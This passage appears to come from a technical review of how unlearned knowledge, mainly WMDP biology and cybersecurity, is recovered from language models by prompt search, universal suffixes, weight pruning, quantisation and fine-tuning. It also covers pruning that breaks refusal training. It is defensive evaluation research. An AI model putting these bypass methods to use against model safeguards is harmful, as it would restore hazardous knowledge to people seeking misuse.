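*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to rewrite the question, whereas repeated sampling keeps the wording fixed. The second model proposes many versions, and a program puts each one to the unlearned model and scores the response. The best-scoring versions become the starting points for the next round of rewriting. The paper describes this as an evolutionary search, and it can try up to 4,220 prompts for each question.

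For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the unlearned model gives to the correct letter, relative to the other three. The search needs these probabilities, which only some companies provide, but not the weights or gradients. For free-text questions, a judging model scores each response by how much of the hidden answer it reveals.

Rybak and colleagues tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 WMDP biology questions. IDKNLL trains the model to say it doesn't know, and IDKDPO does the same using DPO. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own earlier output after lowering the probability of the forget-set words. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the base model for comparison. For comparison with prompt search, the Leak@1000 column gives their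 results for repeated sampling, with up to 1,000 responses and no feedback between them.

| Method | Original question | Leak@1000 | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| UNDIAL | 26% | 51% | 85% |
| IDKDPO | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| NPO | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| GradDiff | 21% | 24% | 31% |

REBEL beats repeated sampling for every method, but the comparison is uneven because REBEL makes about four times as many attempts and varies the wording as well as the response. It is also hard to tell how much the feedback contributes. More than a third of the prompts belong to the first round, when the only feedback available is the original question's score, and in a separate trial on TOFU most of the successes came in the early rounds. Much of the gain may come from trying many wordings.

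It is also unclear what the Leak@1000 column counts. In one example in *REBEL*, the SimNPO model gives the correct letter a probability of 11%. A thousand random draws would almost certainly include that letter, yet SimNPO's score is only 26%. Rybak and colleagues must have required something stricter than a single correct draw, perhaps that the correct letter rank first among the options.

They conclude from the table that the deleted knowledge was latent in these models. For the IDK methods, which are similar to refusal training, this is plausible even without the search results. But the search itself may not show that the knowledge was latent.

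### Did the search recover the answer or force it?

A model that knows no virology still has to rank one of the four answer letters first, and which one depends on the wording of the prompt. The search targets the correct letter and stops as soon as the model ranks it first, so it may find a prompt that produces the right answer from a model that doesn't know it.

If each rewording had only one chance in a thousand of putting the correct letter first, 4,220 independent tries would succeed on 98.5% of the questions. Rewordings of a single question are far from independent, so this overstates the effect of luck. But the search also improves its chances by keeping the wordings that favour the correct letter and building on them.

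The rewriting can also put hints into the question. Depending on how the search is going, the second model is told to add keywords unique to the correct answer, or to contradict the reasoning behind the strongest wrong option. Following such a hint takes reading comprehension but no knowledge of biology. In one example in *REBEL*, the reworded question is about a different property from the original, so the option scored as correct may no longer be the right answer. In another, from TOFU, an intermediate prompt names the city that the model was supposed to have forgotten. PAIR, an older search in which one model writes prompts for another, has the same problem. Diamant and colleagues dropped it from their benchmark because its prompts often contained clues or partial answers.

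The scores are suspiciously high. In tests by Diamant and colleagues, Llama-3-8B scored 69% on this exam before any unlearning. REBEL got 93% from IDKNLL and 85% from UNDIAL, and these gaps are too large to be sampling error on 100 questions. If 69% is roughly right for the Instruct version too, the recovered share for IDKNLL is about 165%, but a probe can't recover more knowledge than unlearning removed. Some of the excess could be real, since the base model might also have scored higher with carefully chosen wording. But Rybak and colleagues report no search on the base model, so this effect can't be distinguished from forcing.

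Thousands of prompts failed to move GradDiff and SimNPO on most questions, which shows that forcing an answer isn't automatic, but not necessarily that it is difficult. In both of the SimNPO examples in *REBEL*, the model initially gave option B more than 80% of the probability. A model stuck on one letter would resist a push towards any other, right or wrong, so its low score could come from this rigidity and isn't good evidence that the knowledge has gone.

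A control search would largely settle whether the method recovers knowledge. It would use the same number of prompts and the same stopping rule, but target a wrong letter chosen at random for each question. If the search reaches wrong letters about as often as right ones, its successes do not show whether the model retains the knowledge. If it reaches the right letter on 93 questions and the wrong one on 20, most of the 93 are probably real recoveries. Rybak and colleagues report neither this control nor a search on a model known to lack the knowledge, although such a model is easy to train with TOFU.

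Even this control would slightly favour the claim of recovery, because the model that rewrites the questions has some knowledge of biology and may produce persuasive hints more easily for true answers than for false ones. An evaluator could check for this by giving the winning prompts to a weak model that scores at chance on the original questions. If that model's score also improves, some of the apparent recovery comes from hints in the prompts.

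Free-text answers are harder to force, because the model has to produce the words itself. On TOFU, REBEL raised the success rate from 4.75% to 36.25% for NPO, from 0% to 22% for IDKDPO and from 0.25% to 16.5% for RMU. These results are stronger for that reason, though guessing still plays a part. For example, one recovered fact is that the fictional author Rajeev Majumdar sets his novels in South Asia, which a model could guess from his name.

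Which methods are weak also depends on the benchmark. SimNPO was the easiest to break on TOFU, at 60%, and nearly the hardest on WMDP. Rybak and colleagues use NPO and SimNPO to argue that other tests don't predict what a prompt search will find. On WMDP, the two methods had similar ordinary scores and similar relearning curves, but REBEL reached 60% with one and 33% with the other. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods and found that those more resistant to jailbreak prompts also tended to be more resistant to relearning. A single pair of models is weak evidence against that finding, particularly since forcing may have affected the scores.

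### Per-question and universal prompts

Answer-forcing is mainly a problem for prompts tuned to a single question. Specifying one of four answer letters takes two bits of information. Choosing one prompt out of 4,220 can convey about 12 bits, so the prompt selected for each question can easily encode that question's answer.

A single rewording used for the whole exam can supply almost none of the answers. The answer key for 1,273 four-choice questions contains 2,546 bits, while picking the best of about twenty rewordings conveys little more than four bits. The 57.3% that Jang and colleagues got from ELM is therefore better evidence of surviving knowledge than the 93% that REBEL got from IDKNLL. An optimised universal prefix, such as GCG produces, falls somewhere in between, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that even such a prefix can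 introduce information of its own.

REBEL needs the correct answer before it can start, so it is useless to someone who wants to misuse a model to find that answer. But once someone has found a universal prompt, it works on questions whose answers the user does not know.

### A universal suffix trained on the base model

A person can also search for a universal prompt without using the unlearned model, if the base model is public. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (AAAI 2025), Yuan, Jin and colleagues call their version the dynamic unlearning attack. It uses a gradient search much like GCG to find one suffix that makes the right answers to several questions more probable. They ran the search on either the unlearned model or the base model, and tested the suffix on the unlearned model in both cases.

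Yuan and colleagues tested unlearning with RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people, such as the novelist Stephen King, rather than with hazardous knowledge. They used NPO to make ten versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each meant to forget a different person, and averaged the results.

Suffixes trained on the base model worked almost as well as those trained on the unlearned model, and in one setting slightly better. So a company that releases an open model and then offers an unlearned version over the internet gains little by keeping the unlearned weights secret. The result may not apply to RMU, where a word in the question sets off noise that a later suffix can't stop.

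The attack reportedly recovered unlearned knowledge in 55.2% of the questions without access to the unlearned model's parameters, but that figure appears to be the models' total score under attack, most of which they earned without any suffix. The plotted results are ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's response, rather than counts of questions. The first version of *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) gives scores of 76.9% for the base model and 40.3% for the NPO models before any attack. The largest gain from a suffix was 15.25 points, which added to 40.3 gives about 55.5, close to the reported 55.2%. Unlearning had removed 36.6 points, and the best suffix regained about 42% of them.

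Yuan and colleagues got the largest gains when they trained the suffix on the test questions themselves, but that suffix might have encoded something about the answers. They also trained suffixes on other questions about the same person, and on questions about five other people. These gains were smaller, but they still exceeded those from questions that GPT-4 had reworded to elicit the answer. A suffix trained only on other people cannot contain the facts about Stephen King, so when it helps a model recall them, the facts almost certainly came from the model.

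## How can removing some of a model's weights bring knowledge back?

A prompt changes only the model's input. Someone who has the weights can also change the model itself, for example by pruning it, which means setting chosen weights to zero. Pruning could restore knowledge, even though it leaves fewer working weights, because an unlearned model may still contain the original knowledge along with something that unlearning added to block it. Removing the weights responsible for the blocking would make that knowledge accessible again.

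RMU, for example, blocks knowledge with noise that a few early layers produce. Zeroing the weights that produce this noise gives the later layers something closer to their usual input, so they can answer again. If unlearning had erased the knowledge, deleting those weights wouldn't bring it back. Pruning only sets weights to zero, so it can't teach a model virology as fine-tuning might, although the choice of which weights to delete could carry some information.

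The hard part is finding the blocking weights among 7 billion others.

### How set difference pruning works

Set difference pruning ranks every weight twice, once by how much it matters on hazardous text and once by how much it matters for general ability. It then deletes the weights that rank high on the hazardous list but not on the general one.

To measure how much a weight matters, one could delete it, run the model again and see how the loss changes, but nobody can afford to do this 7 billion times. The SNIP score, which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr devised in 2018 for shrinking neural networks, estimates the result from the gradient. Setting a weight $w$ to zero moves it by $-w$, so

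$$\mathcal{L}(w=0)-\mathcal{L}(w)\approx -\,w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

The SNIP score is the size of this estimate, ignoring its sign, averaged over a collection of texts $D$:

$$I(w)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left|\,w\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial w}\right|$$

One backward pass per text gives the estimate for every weight. The formula takes the absolute value before averaging, so a weight that helps on one text and hurts on another still gets a high score. Averaging the signed values would cancel the two effects.

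The method ranks weights within each row of a weight matrix, so each weight competes only with others that feed the same output. This keeps a few layers with large gradients from filling the whole list. If $S_{\text{hazard}}(q)$ holds the top $q$ per cent of each row on hazardous text and $S_{\text{general}}(p)$ the top $p$ per cent on general text, the weights to delete are

$$S(p,q)=S_{\text{hazard}}(q)\setminus S_{\text{general}}(p)$$

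Here is an invented row of five weights, scored on one text of each kind.

| Weight | Value | Gradient, hazardous text | Score, hazardous | Gradient, general text | Score, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.7 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

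Suppose the method takes the top two weights from each list. A and B matter most on hazardous text, and B and D matter most on general text. B is on both lists, so the method keeps it and deletes only A. A was a blocking weight, because deleting it should lower the loss on the hazardous text by an estimated 0.40, making that text about one and a half times as likely, while hardly changing the loss on general text.

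Deleting C would instead raise the hazardous loss by 0.12, because its value and gradient have opposite signs. C was therefore helping the model to predict the text. The score doesn't distinguish weights that help from weights that block. If the method took the top three weights from the hazardous list, it would delete both A and C, and the predicted fall in the loss would shrink to 0.28. The hazardous text would still become more likely, because A suppressed it more than C supported it.

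The estimate can also be wrong, as gradients can in prompt search, when the weight to be deleted is large. If either of two weights is enough to block a fact, both may get low scores, because deleting just one would change little. So if pruning recovers nothing, it may have failed to find the weights that block the knowledge.

### Its origin in work on refusals

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced set difference pruning in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They were studying refusal training in Llama-2 chat models and wanted to find the weights that contribute only to refusing. They used 420 harmful instructions paired with the model's own refusals for the hazardous list, and ordinary instructions and answers for the general list. They call the weights "neurons", a word that other papers use for something else.

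Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights raised the model's compliance rate with harmful requests from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. That loss is larger than it seems, because guessing would score roughly 37%, but the model still worked.

Subtracting the general list made a big difference to the model's general accuracy. When Wei and colleagues skipped this step and deleted the weights with the highest scores on the refusal data, the model also stopped refusing, but its general accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Evidently, some of the weights that matter for refusing also matter for other tasks.

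They counted a response as harmful if it lacked the usual refusal phrases, so a pruned model could raise the count by writing nonsense. Accuracy on WMDP is a stricter test in this respect, because a model that pruning has only damaged will score about 25%. Damage alone therefore can't explain a large rise in accuracy.

### What pruning recovered from unlearned models

Łucki and colleagues applied the method to their three altered versions of Zephyr-7B, using the WMDP forget set for the hazardous list and MMLU for the general one. For the biology test, they deleted 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model. Even 0.9% of 7 billion weights is more than 60 million.

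| Method | Bio, before | Bio, after | Recovered share | Cyber, before | Cyber, after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 54.0% | 70% | 27.7% | 41.8% | 95% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 40.4% | 31% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 4% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 50.4% | 62% | 33.5% | 33.6% | 1% |

Pruning had its most striking effect on the RMU model, bringing its cybersecurity score within a point of the base model's 42.6% while its MMLU score went from 57.1% to 57.0%. This fits RMU's design. Whatever blocks the knowledge must start in the three layers that RMU alters, and a compact block should be easier to cut out than one spread throughout the network. Counting the deleted weights in each layer would test this explanation, because if it is right, they should cluster in those three layers or in the places that pass the noise on.

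Pruning raised the cybersecurity scores of the NPO and DPO models by only 0.4 and 0.1 points, which is no evidence of recovery. This does not show that the knowledge was gone, because a little fine-tuning raised both models to 40.0%. For at least the DPO model, which had only learned to refuse, it is more likely that pruning did not remove what was blocking the knowledge.

NPO's biology score has the same problem. Pruning raised it only to 40.4%, but the same model scored 46.0% with an optimised prefix, so pruning left some recoverable knowledge behind. When Dang and colleagues pruned their own NPO model, its score reached 55.9%. The two NPO models were trained differently, which alone could change how easy the block is to find with a gradient-based score.

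Pruning has a practical advantage over prompt search because its results barely depend on how the evaluator formats the questions. With the chat markers added, the pruned models scored 52.4% (RMU), 40.1% (NPO) and 48.1% (DPO) in biology, each within about two and a half points of its score without them. Scores with some optimised prefixes fell by 20 points when the format changed. Changing the format can weaken a prefix because its effect depends on the surrounding text, but it does not restore deleted weights.

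The side effects are harder to judge. In the biology experiments, MMLU scores fell by 0.6 points for RMU and 2.1 for NPO, and rose by 0.7 for DPO. But Łucki and colleagues used MMLU both to decide which weights to spare and to measure the damage. Because the method protects the weights that matter most for MMLU, MMLU is the test least likely to reveal harm. The pruned models could have become worse at writing, programming or other languages without any change in their MMLU scores. Wei and colleagues had avoided this problem by choosing weights with one kind of data and measuring the damage on six unrelated tasks.

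The choice of MMLU may also have helped the recovery. MMLU has the same four-option format as WMDP and includes questions on biology and virology, so protecting the weights that matter for MMLU also protects some that a model needs to answer WMDP questions. The recovered knowledge is still real, because protecting a weight only leaves it unchanged, but a different set of general-knowledge questions might have given a different score.

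### Do the deleted weights store knowledge or block it?

Łucki and colleagues say their method removes weights that only contribute to "storing hazardous knowledge", but in their discussion they refer to critical neurons that "inhibit" that knowledge. These descriptions are incompatible, and only the second fits the results. If the weights had stored the knowledge, deleting them should have lowered accuracy towards 25%, but accuracy rose by 11 to 24 points in biology. Dang and colleagues, who used the same method, describe it as finding neurons that "only contribute to unlearning", which is more accurate.

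The SNIP score is high for weights that support hazardous knowledge as well as for weights that block it, which is probably why the result is confusing. In an ordinary model, the weights that matter only on virology texts would mostly help to predict those texts, so deleting them would be a crude way of unlearning virology. In an unlearned model, the same procedure also selects whatever unlearning added to block that knowledge. The deleted weights are probably a mixture of the two kinds, and accuracy rose, so removing the block must have outweighed any loss of stored knowledge.

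A paper from 2025 suggests how such blocks arise. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, argue that common unlearning methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", which push against the right answer while the neurons that support it carry on as before. Here a neuron is a single number among the model's activations, not a weight. They measure its influence on an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

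$$A=h\cdot\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's value and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer. Like the SNIP score, this multiplies a value by a gradient, but it keeps the sign. A positive $A$ means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative $A$ means that it suppresses it.

Suppose a group of neurons contributes +5 towards the right answer. Unlearning can erase this support by reducing it to zero, or hide it by making other neurons contribute −5. The model stops giving the answer in both cases, so a loss that depends only on the output is the same for both. Training may well find it easier to hide the answer, because the neurons that support a fact usually affect other outputs too, and the retain loss penalises damage to those outputs. A new suppressor can act on the forbidden questions alone.

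Yang and colleagues tested this on two 3-billion-parameter models, using facts about celebrities and the fictional authors in TOFU. They compared each neuron's influence before and after unlearning, using methods including gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and RMU. For most of the methods, negative influence grew considerably more than positive influence fell, whereas erasing the facts should mainly have reduced positive influence. They looked most closely at gradient difference (the GradDiff method that Rybak and colleagues also tested), where the suppressors appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The suppressors may therefore work by cutting the link between a person's name and the fact.

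They also checked whether the activations at intermediate layers favoured the right answer or a randomly chosen wrong one. If the model contained no relevant knowledge, the activations would favour the right answer half the time. After gradient difference, the activations in some later layers favoured it only about 20% of the time. A rate that far below chance requires some information about which answer is right. This is good evidence of suppression, but weaker evidence that the original knowledge survived. Gradient difference trains on the right answers to lower their probability, and that training could itself have supplied the information.

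When Yang and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set, many of the other facts returned and the pattern of influences shifted. With gradient ascent, 68% of the other facts returned, and the correlation between the influences before and after retraining was 0.73. With NPO, 18% returned and the correlation was 0.87. These results fit the idea that retraining disrupts the suppressors, but a larger shift in influences didn't always accompany greater recovery. With gradient difference, 48% of the facts returned, though the correlation was similar to NPO's.

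The account explains the pruning results well, but neither study tested the connection directly. Yang and colleagues did not prune their models or use WMDP. They then built a defence that penalises the growth of negative influence during unlearning. The account also fits NPO and DPO better than RMU, because RMU blocks an answer by scrambling the activations that lead to it, which does not require neurons that oppose that particular answer.

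A direct test of the blocking account would keep the sign of the SNIP estimate and delete only the weights whose removal should make hazardous text more likely. If the account is right, this should recover at least as much knowledge as the unsigned version, and deleting only the weights with the opposite sign should recover none. However, choosing deletions to make the forget set more likely is close to training on it, so a recovery would be weaker evidence that the knowledge was already there.

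### Pruning without a target

Most pruning has nothing to do with recovering knowledge. Developers prune models to make them smaller and cheaper to run, and a common method for this is Wanda, which deletes the lowest-scoring weights throughout the model. Its score for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$I(W_{ij})=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ measures how large that input is over a sample of text. A weight of 0.01 on an input of size 50 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 1 scores only 0.1, so Wanda would delete the larger weight before the smaller one. The aim is to change each layer's output as little as possible. Wanda needs no gradients, and in its usual form it makes no comparison between hazardous and general text.

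Wanda deletes weights that matter little for any kind of text, whereas set difference pruning targets those that matter for one kind, so Wanda should remove a block on hazardous knowledge only by accident. Unlearning typically makes small changes to weights that the model already used for other things. A large weight that has changed slightly still has a high score, so Wanda keeps it along with the change. Wanda might still remove part of the block if that part depends on inputs that are active only on hazardous text. Those inputs would be small over a sample of ordinary text, so their weights would get low scores and Wanda could delete them.

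Wei and colleagues ran a similar test on refusals. When they deleted the weights that SNIP or Wanda scored lowest on their refusal data, the model became slightly harder to jailbreak. Deleting weights at random did much more damage, and general accuracy fell below 50% after they removed only 10%. So the large effects on a safeguard came from choosing weights that it depended on, not from deleting weights in general.

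### Rounding the weights

Quantisation is another change to the weights that can undo unlearning, and developers do it routinely. It stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory, by rounding it to the nearest of a small number of allowed values. In the simplest version,

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring values. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the gap is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both numbers round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, and most of the change survives.

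*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Unlearning methods that try to preserve general ability use small learning rates, so they change the weights only slightly. Models unlearned with these methods kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantising to 8 bits made little difference, as the rounding explanation predicts.

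In one of their comparisons, a model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent scored 13.0 on a test of reproducing the novels' text before 4-bit quantisation and 75.6 after it. A model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 before and 13.6 after. Simple rounding uses no data about the novels, and it didn't raise the score of the model that had never trained on them, so the recovered text must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

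RMU's results on the same benchmark are inconsistent. In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, RMU's score for reproducing the novels rose from 14.2 to 50.5 after 4-bit quantisation. But this RMU model had scored zero on the retain-set questions, and quantisation raised that score to 41.8, so the rounding repaired a badly damaged model as well as undoing the unlearning. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), by contrast, 4-bit quantisation lowered all four of RMU's forget-set scores on MUSE, though it raised all four of NPO's.

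Quantisation has much less effect on hazardous knowledge. Fan and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding brought back MUSE content after unlearning with NPO, but left WMDP accuracy almost unchanged after unlearning with either NPO or RMU. WMDP scores also stayed nearly the same at 8 and 4 bits for the method proposed in *RA²* (2026). *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that biology knowledge returns after 4-bit quantisation of models unlearned by gradient methods, but only by a few points. The largest gain is five points in the abstract and six to seven in the text.

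These small gains count against the simplest version of the rounding explanation. Sadhu and colleagues calculate that unlearning changes individual weights by amounts between 47 and 828 times smaller than the gap between the values quantisation allows, and conclude that quantisation rounds these changes away. If it rounded all of them away, the quantised unlearned model would be identical to the quantised base model, and nearly all the lost accuracy would return.

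The explanation omits weights that lie close to a rounding boundary. If unlearning moves every weight by a hundredth of the gap between rounded values, about one weight in a hundred will cross a boundary and jump by the whole gap, a hundred times further than unlearning moved it. Over millions of weights, the average change is about the same as before rounding, but with a lot of random error added. Quantisation may therefore add error to the effect of unlearning without removing it, and how much knowledge returns will depend on how well the effect withstands that error. A developer who intends to release a 4-bit model has to run the recovery probes on that model as well, because its safety can't be inferred from tests of the full-precision version.

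## How does fine-tuning restore unlearned knowledge?

In relearning, the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model briefly and then tests it again. This takes less ingenuity than prompt search or pruning because the tester doesn't have to work out which words trigger the suppression or which weights carry it. The gradient determines how to change the weights at each training step. Relearning is therefore a useful comparison for the other tests. If a prefix recovers much less knowledge than a short training run does, the prefix has probably missed some of what remains in the model.

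Fine-tuning can also teach a model the subject from scratch, and a tester cannot tell from the score alone whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it anew. The interpretation of a result therefore depends on the texts the tester fine-tuned it on.

### What the training changes

Relearning normally uses the same loss as a model's original training, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to each next token of the text. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Many testers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix $W$:

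$$W'=W+BA$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights, but with $r=8$ the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers and can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions.

That would be a tight limit for teaching a model a new subject, but suppressing one can be much simpler. RMU pushes activations along a single direction, and Łucki and colleagues restored the RMU model's biology score to 64.7% by removing just one direction from the activations at each layer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA recovered unlearned facts faster than full fine-tuning, even when the unlearning could alter every weight. The speeds are only roughly comparable because LoRA's learning rate was 50 times higher, but a small correction was enough to recover the facts.

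### Ten texts that should not contain the answers

Łucki and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune their three altered versions of Zephyr-7B on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, a retain set of general biology, or Wikipedia. The table gives biology accuracy, which was 64.4% for the base model.

| Method | No fine-tuning | 5 forget-set samples | 10 retain-set samples | Recovered share, retain set |
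|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 92% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 66% |

The lower of the two figures for RMU is the better evidence that fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge. The biology questions come from the papers in the forget set, so even five samples from that set could contain an answer or two. Ten texts on general biology should contain none, but after training on them the RMU model got about 400 more questions right.

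The NPO model gained more from ten harmless samples than from five hazardous ones, which suggests that the amount of training mattered more than the content. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models recovered completely, so NPO's unlearning had seemed deeper only because it took more training to reverse.

This supposedly unrelated data covers general biology, which is close to the exam's subject. Li and colleagues avoided using general biology as RMU's retain set for that reason. The DPO and NPO models also trained on multiple-choice questions, while the RMU model trained on ordinary documents. DPO and NPO had discouraged the models from choosing a letter after a biology question, so practising this may have directly reversed the suppression. The recovered knowledge is still real. But a thousand biology questions could also teach a model some biology, so the ten-sample results are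 better evidence that the knowledge was already there.

### How much does the forget set teach?

Results are harder to interpret when a model is fine-tuned on more of the forget set. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), fine-tuning on 60 samples raised the biology accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO from 26% to 63%, and some of that gain could be new learning. The best check is to fine-tune a model that never had the knowledge in the same way, which is possible with TOFU but not with WMDP.

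Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ran this comparison on Llama-3.2-1B. They measured extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model needs less of the answer to complete the rest.

| Model | Before relearning | After retain data | After forget data | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
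| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

Training on the forget set raised RMU's score from 0.105 to 0.420, but it taught almost nothing to the model that had never seen that data. Nearly all of RMU's gain must therefore have come from knowledge already in its weights. This conclusion holds only for the amount of training used in the experiment, because enough training would teach any model the facts.

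The model unlearned with gradient ascent recovered more from training on the retain data than on the forget data, probably because gradient ascent had badly damaged the model. Its score for general usefulness rose from 0.199 to 0.598 after training on the retain data. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a version of Zephyr regained 16.5 points on the unlearned subject while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%. The paper counts this as repair of a collapsed model, not as the return of targeted knowledge. This is a fair criticism of the unlearning method, which had damaged the model's abilities across the board, but it doesn't establish where the right answers came from. Better reading comprehension alone can raise a multiple-choice score a little.

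Relearning speed is another way to tell whether fine-tuning restores old knowledge or teaches it anew. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned artificial grammars and then, through further training, stopped using some of the rules. The network relearned most of these rules much faster than a fresh network learned them, but it lost this advantage if the further training had gone on long enough. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning rather than an unlearning method, but it suggests that a model that had really forgotten something would relearn it no faster than a fresh model would learn it.

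### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to use plenty of forget-set data without teaching the answers. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If history had gone the other way, the weights after unlearning should look no different. In symbols,

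$$I(U(\theta),Y)=0$$

where $\theta$ is the trained weights, $U$ is the unlearning method, $Y$ is the answer, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute how much unlearned information remains in a real model's weights, so researchers estimate it. They collect facts that don't help a model guess one another, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. For example, learning when Juan Carlos became king of Spain doesn't tell a model when Pac-Man came out. If retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second was still in the weights, and retraining has undone whatever was hiding both.

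They used dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions sorted into unrelated categories, and the 785 biology and cybersecurity questions that remained after they removed possible overlaps from WMDP. A fourth collection consisted of invented people's birthdays, which the model had to learn by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

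On facts from the models' original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. On the dates, retraining still recovered much of the forget set even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

The 88% recovery rate is the retrained model's accuracy divided by the original model's, so it includes what the unlearned model could already do. Suppose unlearning cuts a model's accuracy from 64% to 30% and retraining raises it to 56.3%. The recovery rate is 88%, but retraining has restored only 77% of the lost accuracy. A model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 39%. The results are still strong, but the recovery is less complete than 88% suggests.

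Two controls make the method more convincing than most. In the first, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining, not far above chance, so learning some of the birthdays doesn't reveal the others. In the second, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still had the knowledge. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

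In the main experiment, however, the birthdays mostly stayed forgotten. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to erase. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach their facts by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more secure than it would be for virology.

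The recovery rate can also be low when the knowledge is still there. If a model stored each hidden fact in a different place, retraining on some would not expose the rest. The result also depends on the learning rate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning on held-out biology questions once the testers had tried enough learning rates. The design also works only for separate facts, not for a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with others.

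### Text that anyone could find

Most people who want to reverse unlearning won't have the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (*Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, 2025) tested what such people could do with public information. They picked 15 WMDP questions, had GPT-4 write background paragraphs on the subjects, and filtered out anything that contained the answers. They then fine-tuned a model unlearned by gradient ascent on what remained and gave it the multiple-choice exam.

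| Text used for relearning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Relevant background in English | 47.8% |
| Relevant background in German | 43.8% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| None | 24.7% |

The gibberish result shows that further training alone was not enough to restore the knowledge in this case. The German result suggests that the subject matter of the training text restored it, since the exam is in English.

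With RMU, by contrast, relearning raised the model's letter score from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the base model's 51.8%, but its written answers barely improved and often repeated a single token. Hu and colleagues then tried a crude form of pruning, setting the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero before retraining. Removing the noise this way raised a judging model's rating of the written answers from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 10, against 5.9 for the base model, but the letter score fell to 40.3%.

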